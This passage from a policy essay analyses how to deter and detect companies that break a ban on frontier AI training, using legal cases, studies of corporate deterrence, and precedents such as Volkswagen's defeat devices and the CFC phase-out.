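The first of two main doubts about personal liability is that large companies spread decisions among many people. The finance department might approve the budget, the head of research might choose the size of the run, and the board might see only a one-page summary. A lawyer might advise that part of the training did not count towards the limit. Each executive could then claim to have relied on somebody else, and prosecutors would struggle to show that any of them had knowingly taken an unjustifiable risk.

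Prosecutors can find it difficult to prove what a company's most senior executive knew, even with cooperative witnesses. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the US hospital company HealthSouth, was accused of directing a $2.7 billion accounting fraud. Five of the company's former finance chiefs testified against him, but in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under a rule in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that requires top executives to certify their company's accounts personally. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. A training ban could likewise require chief executives to certify every three months how much computation each large run had used. This would make it harder for them to claim that the subject never came up. But as Scrushy's acquittal shows, prosecutors might still fail to prove that a chief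 executive knew the figures were false.

Lawmakers could also let prosecutors convict executives without proving that they knew about the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to correct the problem and had not done so. His fine was $250. Judges would probably be much less willing to accept a 20-year sentence on that basis. A modest personal penalty that prosecutors could nearly always secure might deter more executives than a severe one that they seldom could. The law could keep long sentences for cases with clear evidence of intent.

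### Whether a government would dissolve an AI company

The collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, shows that a prosecution can destroy a company. In March 2002 the US Justice Department charged the firm with obstruction of justice because its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, an energy company it audited. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. Andersen had employed about 85,000 people worldwide.

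The court fined Andersen $500,000 and put it on probation for five years. The firm collapsed mainly because clients left, many before the verdict, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission does not let a convicted firm audit public companies. In 2005, when little of the firm remained, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge's instructions had allowed the jury to convict without finding that Andersen's staff knew they were doing wrong.

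An AI company would be more likely than Arthur Andersen to survive a conviction. Clients hired Andersen mainly for its reputation, and its partners could quickly take those clients to another firm. AI customers pay for a working product, and an illegally trained model might make that product better. A convicted AI company would also keep its chips and data centres. To shut the company down, the government would probably have to dissolve it, because customers might not leave on their own.

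Since Andersen's collapse, prosecutors have often avoided convicting large companies. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file charges and drop them after an agreed period if the company pays, cooperates and reforms. These agreements existed before 2002 but became much more common afterwards. In 2005 KPMG, another of the large accounting firms, admitted to tax-shelter fraud and paid $456 million under such an agreement. A conviction could have left only three firms big enough to audit most of the largest companies.

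Boeing, which makes airliners and military aircraft, is a closer comparison to a frontier AI developer. In 2021 it accepted a $2.5 billion agreement after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The Justice Department concluded in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company said it would plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal, and in 2025 the government settled the case without a conviction. An AI executive could reasonably conclude that the government would be reluctant to destroy a company it depends on, even after the company failed to comply a second time.

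Prosecutors may be more cautious than they need to be. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a US federal conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. If he is right, the government could convict an AI company without destroying it. But the threat of conviction would then deter the company much less than the $1.4 trillion loss in the worked example.

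A court that dissolved the company would have to decide who kept its services running for hospitals, banks and government departments. In an ordinary dissolution, liquidators sell what the company owns, pay its debts and give the rest to shareholders. If shareholders of the $1.4 trillion company recovered half its value this way, the detection probability needed to deter a $70 billion violation would rise from 5% to 9%. If directors also thought the government had only a one-in-ten chance of going through with the dissolution, the required probability would be 50%.

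Bank regulators can punish a failed bank's owners without abandoning its customers. When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation often takes it over on a Friday and reopens its branches under another bank by Monday. Depositors keep access to their insured money, while shareholders usually lose everything. A law could similarly let the government take over an AI company that broke the ban, cancel its shares, replace its management and keep its legal products running. If directors thought detection had an 80% chance of leading to such a takeover, a detection probability of about 6% would be enough to deter the same violation.

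This is a more believable threat than closing the company, but running an AI developer is harder than transferring deposits, and key staff might leave. A government that took over a frontier developer might also be tempted to continue the forbidden training itself. S. 2938 would at least require officials to study a similar step, nationalisation, among the options for controlling superintelligence development.

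### Giving a violator a reason to stop

Marginal deterrence still matters after an illegal run has begun, because executives can change their minds. If a small breach already means dissolution and 20 years in prison, the penalties give them no reason to stop, and lying to inspectors, destroying records or threatening a whistleblower would add little to their punishment.

Suppose a company has just passed the limit and would gain another $60 billion by finishing its run. It thinks it has a 20% chance of getting caught whether or not it continues, and it would lose the model if caught. It therefore has an 80% chance of keeping the extra $60 billion. To make stopping worthwhile, the penalty for a finished run would have to be at least $240 billion higher than the penalty for an abandoned one. The law could create that gap for the $1.4 trillion company, but not for a company worth $140 billion,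 because taking everything it owned would not be enough. For the smaller company, inspectors would have to raise the chance of detection instead.

A fine that grows daily would at least give the company a reason to stop sooner. But if the $70 billion gain came from a 90-day run, each day would add about $780 million on average. A daily fine of $1 million, like the minimum in S. 2938, would make almost no difference. To offset the gain, the fine would have to be hundreds of times larger, and larger still if the company might escape detection.

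The Sanders-Casar bill could make companies less willing to stop an illegal training run once it has started. The sponsors' summary says the penalties would also apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban, which is useful for catching a run before it reaches the limit. However, American federal courts generally do not accept a change of mind as a defence once someone has taken a substantial step towards a crime. An executive who cancelled an illegal run halfway might therefore still face prison, and might decide that finishing it was no riskier.

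Lawmakers could solve this by promising much lighter penalties to a company that stopped, reported the run and surrendered every saved copy of the model. The Justice Department already does something similar with price-fixing cartels, whose first member to confess can escape criminal prosecution. The promise might encourage a few companies to start a run, knowing that they could stop later and face a lighter penalty. That risk seems small if the company must hand over the unfinished model, though inspectors would struggle to prove that it had kept no copy.

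### Stopping a run before it finishes

A court can issue an injunction to stop an illegal training run, and officials can enforce it by disconnecting the chips or cutting their power. This may matter more than any later punishment, because the company never gets the finished model. It could therefore stop even leaders who expect the model to protect them from punishment.

In an emergency, a US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side. The order can last up to 14 days. The government would have to show that it was likely to win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm, which is much easier than proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors could then spend months establishing who was responsible.

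A lower standard of proof also makes sense because a temporary shutdown does much less damage if officials are wrong. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, leaving 10,000 H100s idle for a week costs about $3.4 million, and the company could then resume training from its last saved copy of the model. Arthur Andersen, by contrast, never recovered from its conviction, even though the Supreme Court later overturned it.

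Legal delays can still let the company finish. Let L be the length of the run in days, m the average number of days inspectors need to find it, and d the number of days between discovery and shutdown. If inspectors are equally likely to find the run on any day, given that they have not found it yet, the chance of stopping it in time is

1 − e^(−(L − d)/m)

If a training run lasts 90 days and inspectors take 60 days on average to find it, officials have a 78% chance of stopping it before it finishes, provided they can shut it down as soon as it is found. A month of legal argument before the shutdown reduces that chance to 63%, and two months reduce it to 39%. A ban should therefore keep a shutdown order in force while the company appeals.

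The Sanders-Casar bill would allow an order to disconnect a data centre from the internet, but this might not stop a training run, because the chips exchange results over the building's own network. The bill would also allow an order to make a system inoperative, which could stop the run if the law counted an unfinished model as a system. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model from the market, which is of little use against a model that the company has not released.

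Officials could disable only the fast connections between groups of chips, much as Scher and Thiergart suggest doing in advance, to avoid cutting off customers. Inspectors would first have to work out which connections to disable and make sure they had physical access to them. A company that had already decided to break the ban might ignore a court order, but it could not continue the run without those connections.

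Interruption alone is a weak deterrent, because a company that loses only a few weeks of chip time may try again. If officials have a 78% chance of stopping each attempt, a company that makes three attempts has a 53% chance of finishing at least one. After the first attempt, officials would need to confiscate the saved copies of the model and either remove the chips or keep inspectors beside them.

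## What studies of corporate law-breaking show

The calculations so far assume that companies respond to the chance of detection and the size of the penalty roughly as Becker's theory predicts. Researchers have tested this assumption by studying companies that polluted rivers, falsified their accounts or fixed prices. Enforcement seems to change companies' behaviour, but most of the evidence concerns modest fines for routine offences, not penalties that could put a company out of business.

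### Reviews of the evidence

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of how laws, inspections and punishment affect corporate offending. It grouped the results by type of enforcement and method and calculated 25 averages. Sixteen suggested a deterrent effect, but only four were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them.

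The table gives their average results for offending by companies, from studies that compared companies at a single point in time. A positive number means less offending where enforcement was stronger. Correlations range from −1 to 1. Differences between groups are in standard deviations, which measure how widely results vary.

| Type of enforcement | Measure | Average effect | 95% range | Results pooled |
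|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | Difference between groups | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 5 |
| Punishment | Correlation | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 | 10 |
| Punishment | Difference between groups | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 | 5 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Correlation | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 | 18 |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | Difference between groups | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 | 8 |
| Several types together | Correlation | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 | 6 |

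Regulatory policy appeared to work well in studies that compared two groups of firms, but not at all in studies that measured correlations. Combining several types of enforcement had a more consistent effect on both companies and individual offenders. That effect was still small, with a correlation of 0.11, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a later and narrower review by much the same team, pooled 80 results from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only type of enforcement that significantly deterred companies by itself, though not in every kind of study. Combined measures again deterred both companies and individuals. The reviewers recommend a mix of measures that includes consistent inspections, along with cooperation or education for the industry. They compare this to the "responsive regulation"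 of the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves on to harsher penalties if persuasion fails. Braithwaite, in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), praised them for finding so many useful studies but noted the limits of those studies for most of the tests.

These weak results do not show that punishment fails. Companies that break the law usually face a low risk of detection and mild penalties, so Becker's model would also predict little deterrence. One of the estimated average effects of punishment also has an uncertainty range that includes both a large benefit and a large harm.

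The studies' methods are a bigger problem. Regulators often inspect firms they already suspect, which can make it look as if inspections cause offences. Simpson and colleagues found that older studies generally showed stronger deterrence. Experiments showed less deterrence than other designs in the two cases where they could compare them. Some of the apparent deterrence may therefore come from poor research design.

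The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has high confidence in the review by Simpson and colleagues but low confidence in the one by Schell-Busey and colleagues. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) sets out plans for a newer synthesis, which the Initiative lists as ongoing.

### Fines and inspections at paper mills

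Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following the same firms over time. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large US pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report its discharges of two common water pollutants every month, and regulators inspected it about once a year. In that period, the mills exceeded their limits 423 times and regulators imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

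A fine on one mill reduced the chance of a violation across the state by about 64% the following year and about 27% the year after. The fined mill improved only slightly more than its neighbours. The other mills had apparently learned that their regulator was willing to punish. Formal warnings had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations for about a year, but by much less than an extra fine.

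Shimshack and Ward corrected for regulators' tendency to inspect mills they suspected of violations. Without that correction, inspections were associated with more violations rather than fewer. The result for fines also holds in a simple comparison, which showed 62% fewer violations in the years after a fine. But only eight of the 23 authorities imposed any fines, and a regulator that starts fining mills may be getting tougher in other ways too.

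The size of the fine seemed to matter less than its existence. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by about 0.11%. If that held for bigger changes, doubling a fine would prevent roughly 7% of violations. The comparison between size and existence is crude because the measure mixes the size of fines with whether there was a fine at all. In a 2013 review of research on ordinary crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin likewise concluded that the likelihood of capture deters much more than the severity of punishment. Severity still has some effect. Shimshack and Ward cite a study in which Sarah Stafford found fewer hazardous-waste violations after the maximum penalty rose.

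Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed this and similar research in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*. They concluded that enforcement reduces later violations, both at the targeted plant and at others. They also found that it significantly reduces pollution, which matters because firms could in principle improve their compliance records without polluting less.

Firms may still behave differently when nobody is checking. Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported higher discharges when an inspector was present, but their test would have missed a mill that quickly reduced its discharges for the visit. In 2021, the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to study American areas where official air monitors ran one day in six, on a known schedule. The air was dirtier on the days the monitors were off. Inspectors enforcing a training ban would therefore need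 to visit unpredictably, since a company could pause a secret run and resume it after they left.

### Why firms comply when penalties are low

The mills complied far more often than the fines alone can explain. Regulators imposed about one fine for every 18 violations, so the expected fine was about $2,700 per violation. Yet about 98% of the mills stayed within their limits in an average month.

In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington noted that American regulators inspected factories infrequently and rarely fined the violators they found, but most factories complied most of the time. He showed that regulators could get more compliance from small fines by concentrating inspections on firms with bad records.

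Suppose compliance costs a firm $1 million a year and the fine is $400,000. If inspectors treated all firms alike, none would comply, because being fined every year would still cost less than complying. Now suppose the regulator divides firms into two groups. Trusted firms have a 10% chance of inspection each year and pay no fine for a first offence, but those caught violating the rules move to the suspect group. Suspect firms have a 50% chance of inspection and return to the trusted group once an inspector finds them complying.

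A suspect firm that keeps violating pays an average of $200,000 a year for as long as it continues. A firm that violates while trusted and complies while suspect spends only a sixth of its time under suspicion, so compliance costs it an average of about $167,000 a year. It therefore pays to comply while under suspicion. In general, if a and b are the chances of inspection in the trusted and suspect groups, c is the yearly cost of compliance and F is the fine, suspect firms comply when

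bF ≥ c × a / (a + b)

This version leaves out the firm's preference for money now over money later. Targeting also has limits, since the firm in the example still breaks the rules five-sixths of the time.

Recent work suggests that targeting repeat offenders reduces harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency treats repeat air polluters more harshly than first offenders. In a 2020 study, Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer estimated that ending this practice, while keeping fines constant, would increase pollution damage by 164%. The estimate comes from a model of how plants decide to invest in cleaner equipment, not from an actual policy change.

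Another explanation is that fines are only a small part of what violators lose. In fiscal 2011, the EPA fined companies $168 million but required them to spend about $19 billion on controlling pollution, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*. A company may also depend on a permit the regulator could refuse to renew, or fear losing the trust of customers and neighbours. Some managers obey the law because they think they should. *Environmental enforcement and compliance*, a survey of research on pollution, safety and tax, concludes that deterrence is important but cannot fully explain how firms behave.

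The puzzle may also be smaller than it looks. In 2006, Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle examined Norwegian enforcement records and found that minor violations were common and largely unpunished, while serious ones were rarer and carried a credible threat of harsh punishment. This pattern is much closer to what Becker's theory predicts. It is also more encouraging for a training ban, since a government would be more likely to treat a secret frontier training run as a serious offence than as a paperwork error.

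### How much corporate crime goes undetected

Records of punished companies leave out those that broke the law and got away with it. Researchers can estimate how many there are when scrutiny suddenly increases for some companies and not for others. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) does this using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited about a fifth of large US public companies. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's former clients were examined unusually closely by their new auditors, journalists and short sellers.

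Suppose these investigators exposed old frauds at 3% of Andersen's former clients, while normal scrutiny exposed them at 1% of other companies. If Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, normal scrutiny was catching at most a third of frauds, and possibly less, because even the closer scrutiny may have missed some. The method depends on that assumption about Andersen's clients, and Dyck and colleagues support it by citing earlier studies that found no difference in how often the two groups had to correct their accounts.

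The estimates ranged from 29% for frauds that auditors uncovered to 52% for cases in which the SEC published an enforcement release. Dyck and colleagues consider 33% the best figure, with a 95% range from 24% to 45%. In their 2014 draft, they had estimated about a quarter. Using the 33% figure, they calculate that 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They count alleged frauds that companies settled out of court, so some cases might not have led to a conviction.

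Price-fixing cartels, in which competing companies secretly agree on prices, are harder to count. *Price Fixing* (Bryant and Eckard, 1991) used how long cartels had lasted in a large sample of federal cases to estimate that the US authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of catching a given cartel in any year. Later studies using similar methods found about 13% in Europe and 24% in developing countries.

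People often misread these figures, as Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, explain. (This is Joseph Harrington, a different economist, who admits to having made the mistake himself.) Cartels often collapse by themselves, so their duration shows how often they end but not how often the authorities end them. Let D be the yearly chance that a cartel ends for any reason, and d the chance that the authorities discover it. If discovery is equally likely whether or not the cartel has just collapsed, the share that is never found is

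1 − d/D

The data on how long cartels last are consistent with a yearly rate of discovery of 15%, 5% or 1%. At 15%, the authorities end every cartel themselves and none escape. At 5%, two-thirds end without being discovered, and at 1%, about 93% do. Even at a 15% rate, the authorities would have only a 4% chance of finding a three-month training run before it ended, though they would have a 56% chance of finding the violation within five years if the evidence lasted that long.

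Neither method would work well for a training ban, because an authority would oversee only a few developers and might never catch one. The authority could instead test its inspectors by secretly asking a data centre to disguise a permitted training job as inference. Inspecting sites at random would also help. If inspectors checked 100 randomly chosen sites and found no violations, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all sites were breaking the ban, provided they would recognise a violation. Even then, one very large training run could go undetected.

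### Leniency for the first to confess

Governments have had more success at getting cartel members to report each other. In 1993, the US Justice Department began automatically granting leniency to the first member to confess, if it did so before an investigation began and met certain other conditions. In 2009, the economist Nathan Miller studied 20 years of US cartel cases from before and after the change. He found that discoveries rose at first and later fell below their old level, as one would expect if leniency made members rush to confess and then kept new cartels from forming. He estimated that leniency raised the rate of detection by 62% and reduced the formation of new cartels by 59%. Those percentages depend on his model, since nobody can observe the cartels that stayed hidden.

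Leniency works mainly because each cartel member worries that another will confess first. A company that trains in secret alone has no partner who might confess. Harrington and Wei also note that a member of a working cartel gives up future profits by confessing, which makes confession more attractive after the cartel collapses. Similarly, a company with a useful secret model would have a continuing reason to stay silent.

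The race to confess could take place inside the company instead. Consider a manager who expects to gain $5 million from the secret run and fears prison as much as losing $50 million. Confessing first means giving up the gain but avoiding prison. If x is the chance that a colleague will otherwise confess first, staying silent is worth, in millions of dollars,

5(1 − x) − 50x

This turns negative once x exceeds about 9%, so even mild distrust among colleagues could make confession the better choice. A promise of immunity for the first insider to come forward would create that distrust, and a reward would strengthen it. Individuals have exposed cartels. For example, an Archer Daniels Midland employee became an FBI informant on price-fixing in lysine, an animal-feed additive.

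Managers who own many shares might still stay silent, because confessing could lead to the company being dissolved. Leniency between companies would still be useful if a cloud provider or a second developer had taken part, or if a new owner discovered the run after buying the company.

### A few large companies and one large temptation

Frontier developers differ from paper mills in ways that would mostly make them harder to deter. The mills reported their own violations, so they learned from a neighbour's fine that the regulator would punish offences it already knew about. A company training in secret would also have to judge whether anyone would find out. With only a handful of frontier developers, there might also be no earlier case to learn from. An authority could establish a reputation for punishing violations sooner by promptly fining companies for smaller offences, such as failing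 to register chips or turning inspectors away. The mills did not respond to formal warnings, which suggests that the authority should not rely on them.

A company's large size is little reason to expect it to obey the law. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005) studied air pollution at 116 pulp and paper mills and found that large plants complied less often than small ones. Plants owned by larger firms also responded less to inspections, but more to other enforcement actions. The companies in the fraud study were also large, and had auditors, analysts and regulators watching them.

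Small risks add up quickly across companies. If each of five frontier developers had an independent 10% chance of breaking a ban in a given year, a figure used only for illustration, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41%. A secret training run needs a deliberate plan, thousands of chips and dozens of people who know about it, whereas a few executives can start an accounting fraud by hiding one bad quarter.

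Targeted inspection also deters much less when a single offence is worth so much. In Harrington's model, suspect firms comply because they expect to deal with the regulator for years and want to regain its trust. A company that hopes to gain a decisive lead from one secret run may not care how often inspectors visit afterwards. Inspectors would therefore have to watch every frontier developer as closely as a known offender from the first day, which is affordable because there are so few developers.

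The mills' high rate of compliance suggests that many companies obey the law even when the expected fine is trivial, and frontier developers may well have the same habits and respect for legal advice. But a mill that exceeded its limit for a month probably saved very little compared with what a secret frontier model could be worth, and a manager who obeys the law when breaking it would save little may not do so when $70 billion is at stake.

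## Past bans: when industries complied and when they cheated

No government has banned anything quite like frontier training, but three older restrictions covered work that was very valuable to the people doing it. Diesel engine makers cheated on exhaust limits for years. Large chemical companies stopped producing gases that damage the ozone layer, though somebody later resumed production in secret. Biologists halted risky gene-splicing experiments when their colleagues asked them to, but a leading laboratory later broke the official rules during a race for a valuable gene.

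### Truck engines with two settings

An engine maker needs approval from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new engine in the United States. In the 1990s, the agency tested truck engines in a laboratory for 20 minutes under a pattern that imitated stop-and-go city driving. Computers controlled the engines by then, so a manufacturer could program them to run cleanly during that pattern and to save fuel at steady highway speeds. At those speeds, the engines emitted far more nitrogen oxides, gases that form smog and can cause bronchitis and premature death. The Clean Air Act prohibits such software, known as a defeat device.

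The EPA discovered the problem in 1997 by testing one company's engine. In October 1998, seven manufacturers with 95% of the US market for heavy diesel engines settled the charges against them. About 1.3 million engines were involved, and they emitted up to three times the legal limit on the highway, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998). Their excess emissions in 1998 equaled 6% of all the nitrogen oxides from American vehicles and industry. Heavy Duty Trucking (1998) reported that some of the engines went on sale as early as 1988, so the software may have gone undetected for about nine years.

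The companies paid $83.4 million in civil penalties, then a record for US environmental law, and nobody went to prison. The companies also agreed to spend more than $850 million on cleaner engines, recalls and new tests, and $109.5 million on research and other projects. The penalty came to $64 per engine, and the whole settlement to about $800 per engine. Some of the money went on cleaner engines that the companies would have needed anyway as limits tightened. Most trucks already on the road could keep polluting until their owners had the engines rebuilt.

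The manufacturers denied breaking the law and claimed that the EPA had known about their designs (Transport Topics, *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*). A vice president at Mack, one of the seven, said the agency's conduct "borders on a crime" (Transport Topics, *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA*). Because the companies settled, no court decided who was right.

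Competition may explain why almost the whole industry used such software. Trucking firms spend heavily on fuel, so an honest engine maker would have lost customers to rivals whose engines burned less fuel. This loss from complying while others cheat is L in the earlier formula for rivalry between AI companies. But the companies may also have shared a loose interpretation of the rules, that an engine only had to pass the official test.

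Either explanation would be worrying under a training ban. If one AI developer seemed to be pulling ahead, the others might suspect it of cheating and feel pressure to cheat too. If all of them adopted the same convenient reading of what counts towards the compute threshold, each would have less reason to fear punishment, because a government could hardly dissolve every frontier developer at once.

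### Volkswagen's "clean diesel" cars

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for American cars that had to meet stricter limits on nitrogen oxides. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would want to buy, so they chose to cheat. US regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using published patterns of speeding up and slowing down. Volkswagen's software turned the emission controls fully on when it detected those patterns. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

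Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from the 2009 to the 2016 model years, and by its own count about 11 million worldwide had similar software. In 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail, and engineers suspected that the test setting was wearing them out. They explained the software to two senior managers, who, prosecutors alleged, encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014 the company improved the software by adding a check for whether the steering wheel was being turned, because testers don't steer a car on rollers. It installed the change in existing cars and told customers that the update would reduce emissions problems.

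Outsiders exposed Volkswagen's cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on real roads with portable equipment. They found that some Volkswagen models polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and published their results in March 2014. California's air regulator and the EPA then questioned the company for about 18 months, while its employees blamed technical faults.

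The regulators eventually told Volkswagen they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. In August 2015 an employee, against instructions, told Californian officials about the two settings, and the company formally admitted the cheating in early September. Volkswagen had hidden it for about seven years after the cars first went on sale in America, including a year and a half after the evidence was public. Refusing to approve new models achieved more than months of questions, which suggests that inspectors enforcing a training ban should be able to halt work at a data centre until its owner explains a suspicious reading.

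Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. Earlier agreements, mainly to buy back or repair the cars and reduce pollution elsewhere, were worth up to $15.7 billion. The total is about $20 billion, or $34,000 for every car in the United States with the software, which is more than many buyers paid for one. Volkswagen has put its worldwide costs at more than €30 billion.

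Two employees went to prison in the United States. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, received 40 months, and Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan, received seven years. The FBI had arrested Schmidt while he was visiting Miami in January 2017. Most of the others American prosecutors charged stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. In May 2025 a German court sentenced two former managers to prison, one for four and a half years and the other for two years and seven months, and gave two others suspended sentences. All four could still appeal. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until September 2015, faced charges in both countries, but his German trial stopped in 2024 because of his health.

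### Why earlier penalties did not stop Volkswagen

Volkswagen's managers had plenty of warning that defeat devices were illegal. Besides the truck engine makers, General Motors had paid $45 million in 1995 over software in 500,000 Cadillacs, and Honda and Ford had settled similar charges in June 1998 for $267 million and $7.8 million. Volkswagen itself had paid $120,000 in 1974 over switches that turned off pollution controls in cold weather.

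However, those penalties were too small to deter much. Suppose, for illustration, that Volkswagen expected to earn $3,000 on each of its 590,000 American diesels, or about $1.8 billion. At the 1998 rate of roughly $800 per engine, getting caught would have cost it about $470 million, so cheating would have paid even if detection were certain. If managers had expected to lose $20 billion if caught, a 9% chance of detection would have been enough to deter them. But nobody had ever faced a penalty that large for a defeat device. The earlier cases had also ended without prison sentences, so managers had little reason to fear prison themselves.

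The regulators also left a large gap in their testing. The 1998 settlements required truck engines to pass extra tests, but officials still approved cars mainly through laboratory tests that used published driving patterns. A carmaker could therefore design software specifically to pass those tests.

Once the first illegal cars had been sold, the managers had to either confess to selling them or keep hiding the software, and every new sale made confessing more expensive. This is a real example of penalties that give violators no reason to stop.

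Volkswagen's punishment may not have changed the industry quickly. Cummins, one of the seven companies in the 1998 settlements, paid a record penalty and was later accused of much the same thing again. In December 2023 it agreed to pay $1.675 billion over defeat devices in about 630,000 pickup trucks from the 2013 to 2019 model years, some of which went on sale after the Volkswagen scandal. It did not admit wrongdoing. EPA's *Cummins Engine Company Diesel Engine Clean Air Act Settlement* also lists an earlier agreement, Cummins's second, about alleged failures to comply with the 1998 decree.

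The 1998 settlements helped to catch Volkswagen, although they had not deterred it. David Carder, who led the West Virginia team, had belonged to a university group that pioneered portable emissions testing as part of those settlements, according to Transport Topics. The money spent on better detection therefore seems to have done more good than the fines. A government that punished a first breach of a training ban could likewise make the offender pay for research into monitoring data centres.

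A disguised training run would resemble Volkswagen's scheme because the company would show inspectors one kind of activity while its machines did another. But anyone could buy a Volkswagen, attach instruments to it and drive it around Los Angeles, whereas a secret AI model would stay inside the company. Outsiders could not test the model unless the company used it to improve something it sold.

### Why chemical companies accepted a phase-out

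Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The largest producer, the American company DuPont, spent more than a decade arguing that the evidence did not justify strict limits. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but production for other uses continued.

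DuPont began to change its position in 1986, when it said it would support international limits on CFCs. The following year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production over about a decade. On 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman still told US senators that the science did not support drastic cuts. Less than two weeks later, a panel of scientists reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments later tightened the treaty to require industrial countries to end nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

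DuPont could afford to give up CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue. It was also developing substitutes, but these would cost more, so few customers would switch unless CFCs were banned. In 1997 the management researchers James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued that DuPont supported regulation partly to exploit this opportunity. The timing of the 1988 announcement suggests that the new evidence mattered too, but having substitutes nearly ready would have made that evidence much easier to accept.

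DuPont also wanted any limits to bind its foreign competitors, because if the United States had acted alone, customers could have bought CFCs from abroad. The Montreal Protocol addressed this by restricting trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. In 1990, governments added a fund to help developing countries pay for the switch away from CFCs.

DuPont is the best precedent for AI executives who say they would accept limits if everyone else had to. It opposed domestic rules but then complied with an international ban, so such statements are not always an excuse. But the comparison depends heavily on what the company could still sell. Google earns most of its money from advertising and could survive a training ban much as DuPont survived the end of CFCs. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI. They could keep selling existing models and build smaller ones, but these would not replace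 the more powerful models that their investors are paying for.

The phase-out worked very well overall. Emissions of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam, fell from about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to 54,000 a year between 2002 and 2012, and much of what remained leaked from old foam and equipment. Some smaller traders cheated. In the mid-1990s, smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year into the United States, where owners of older cars still needed the gas for their air conditioning and the legal supply had become expensive. The large producers had little reason to cheat because they were selling the substitutes.

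### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, so the amount in the air should have fallen faster each year as old foam had less gas left to leak. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that the decline instead slowed by about half after 2012 at measuring stations far from any factory. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, though with a wide margin of error.

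They then had to rule out innocent explanations. Changes in the winds could have slowed the decline by moving less CFC-11 into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight destroys it. But the gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, which pointed to a new source in the north. CFC-11 levels at an observatory in Hawaii had begun to rise and fall with industrial pollutants blown in from eastern Asia. Computer models of the atmosphere suggested that unusual winds might account for at most half of the apparent increase in emissions.

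Old foam was another possible source, but to explain the measurements it would have had to leak twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier, with no obvious reason for the change. Demolished buildings release some of the gas, but emissions had been falling in the United States, which used a great deal of CFC-11 in the 1970s. About five years after the increase began, Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it.

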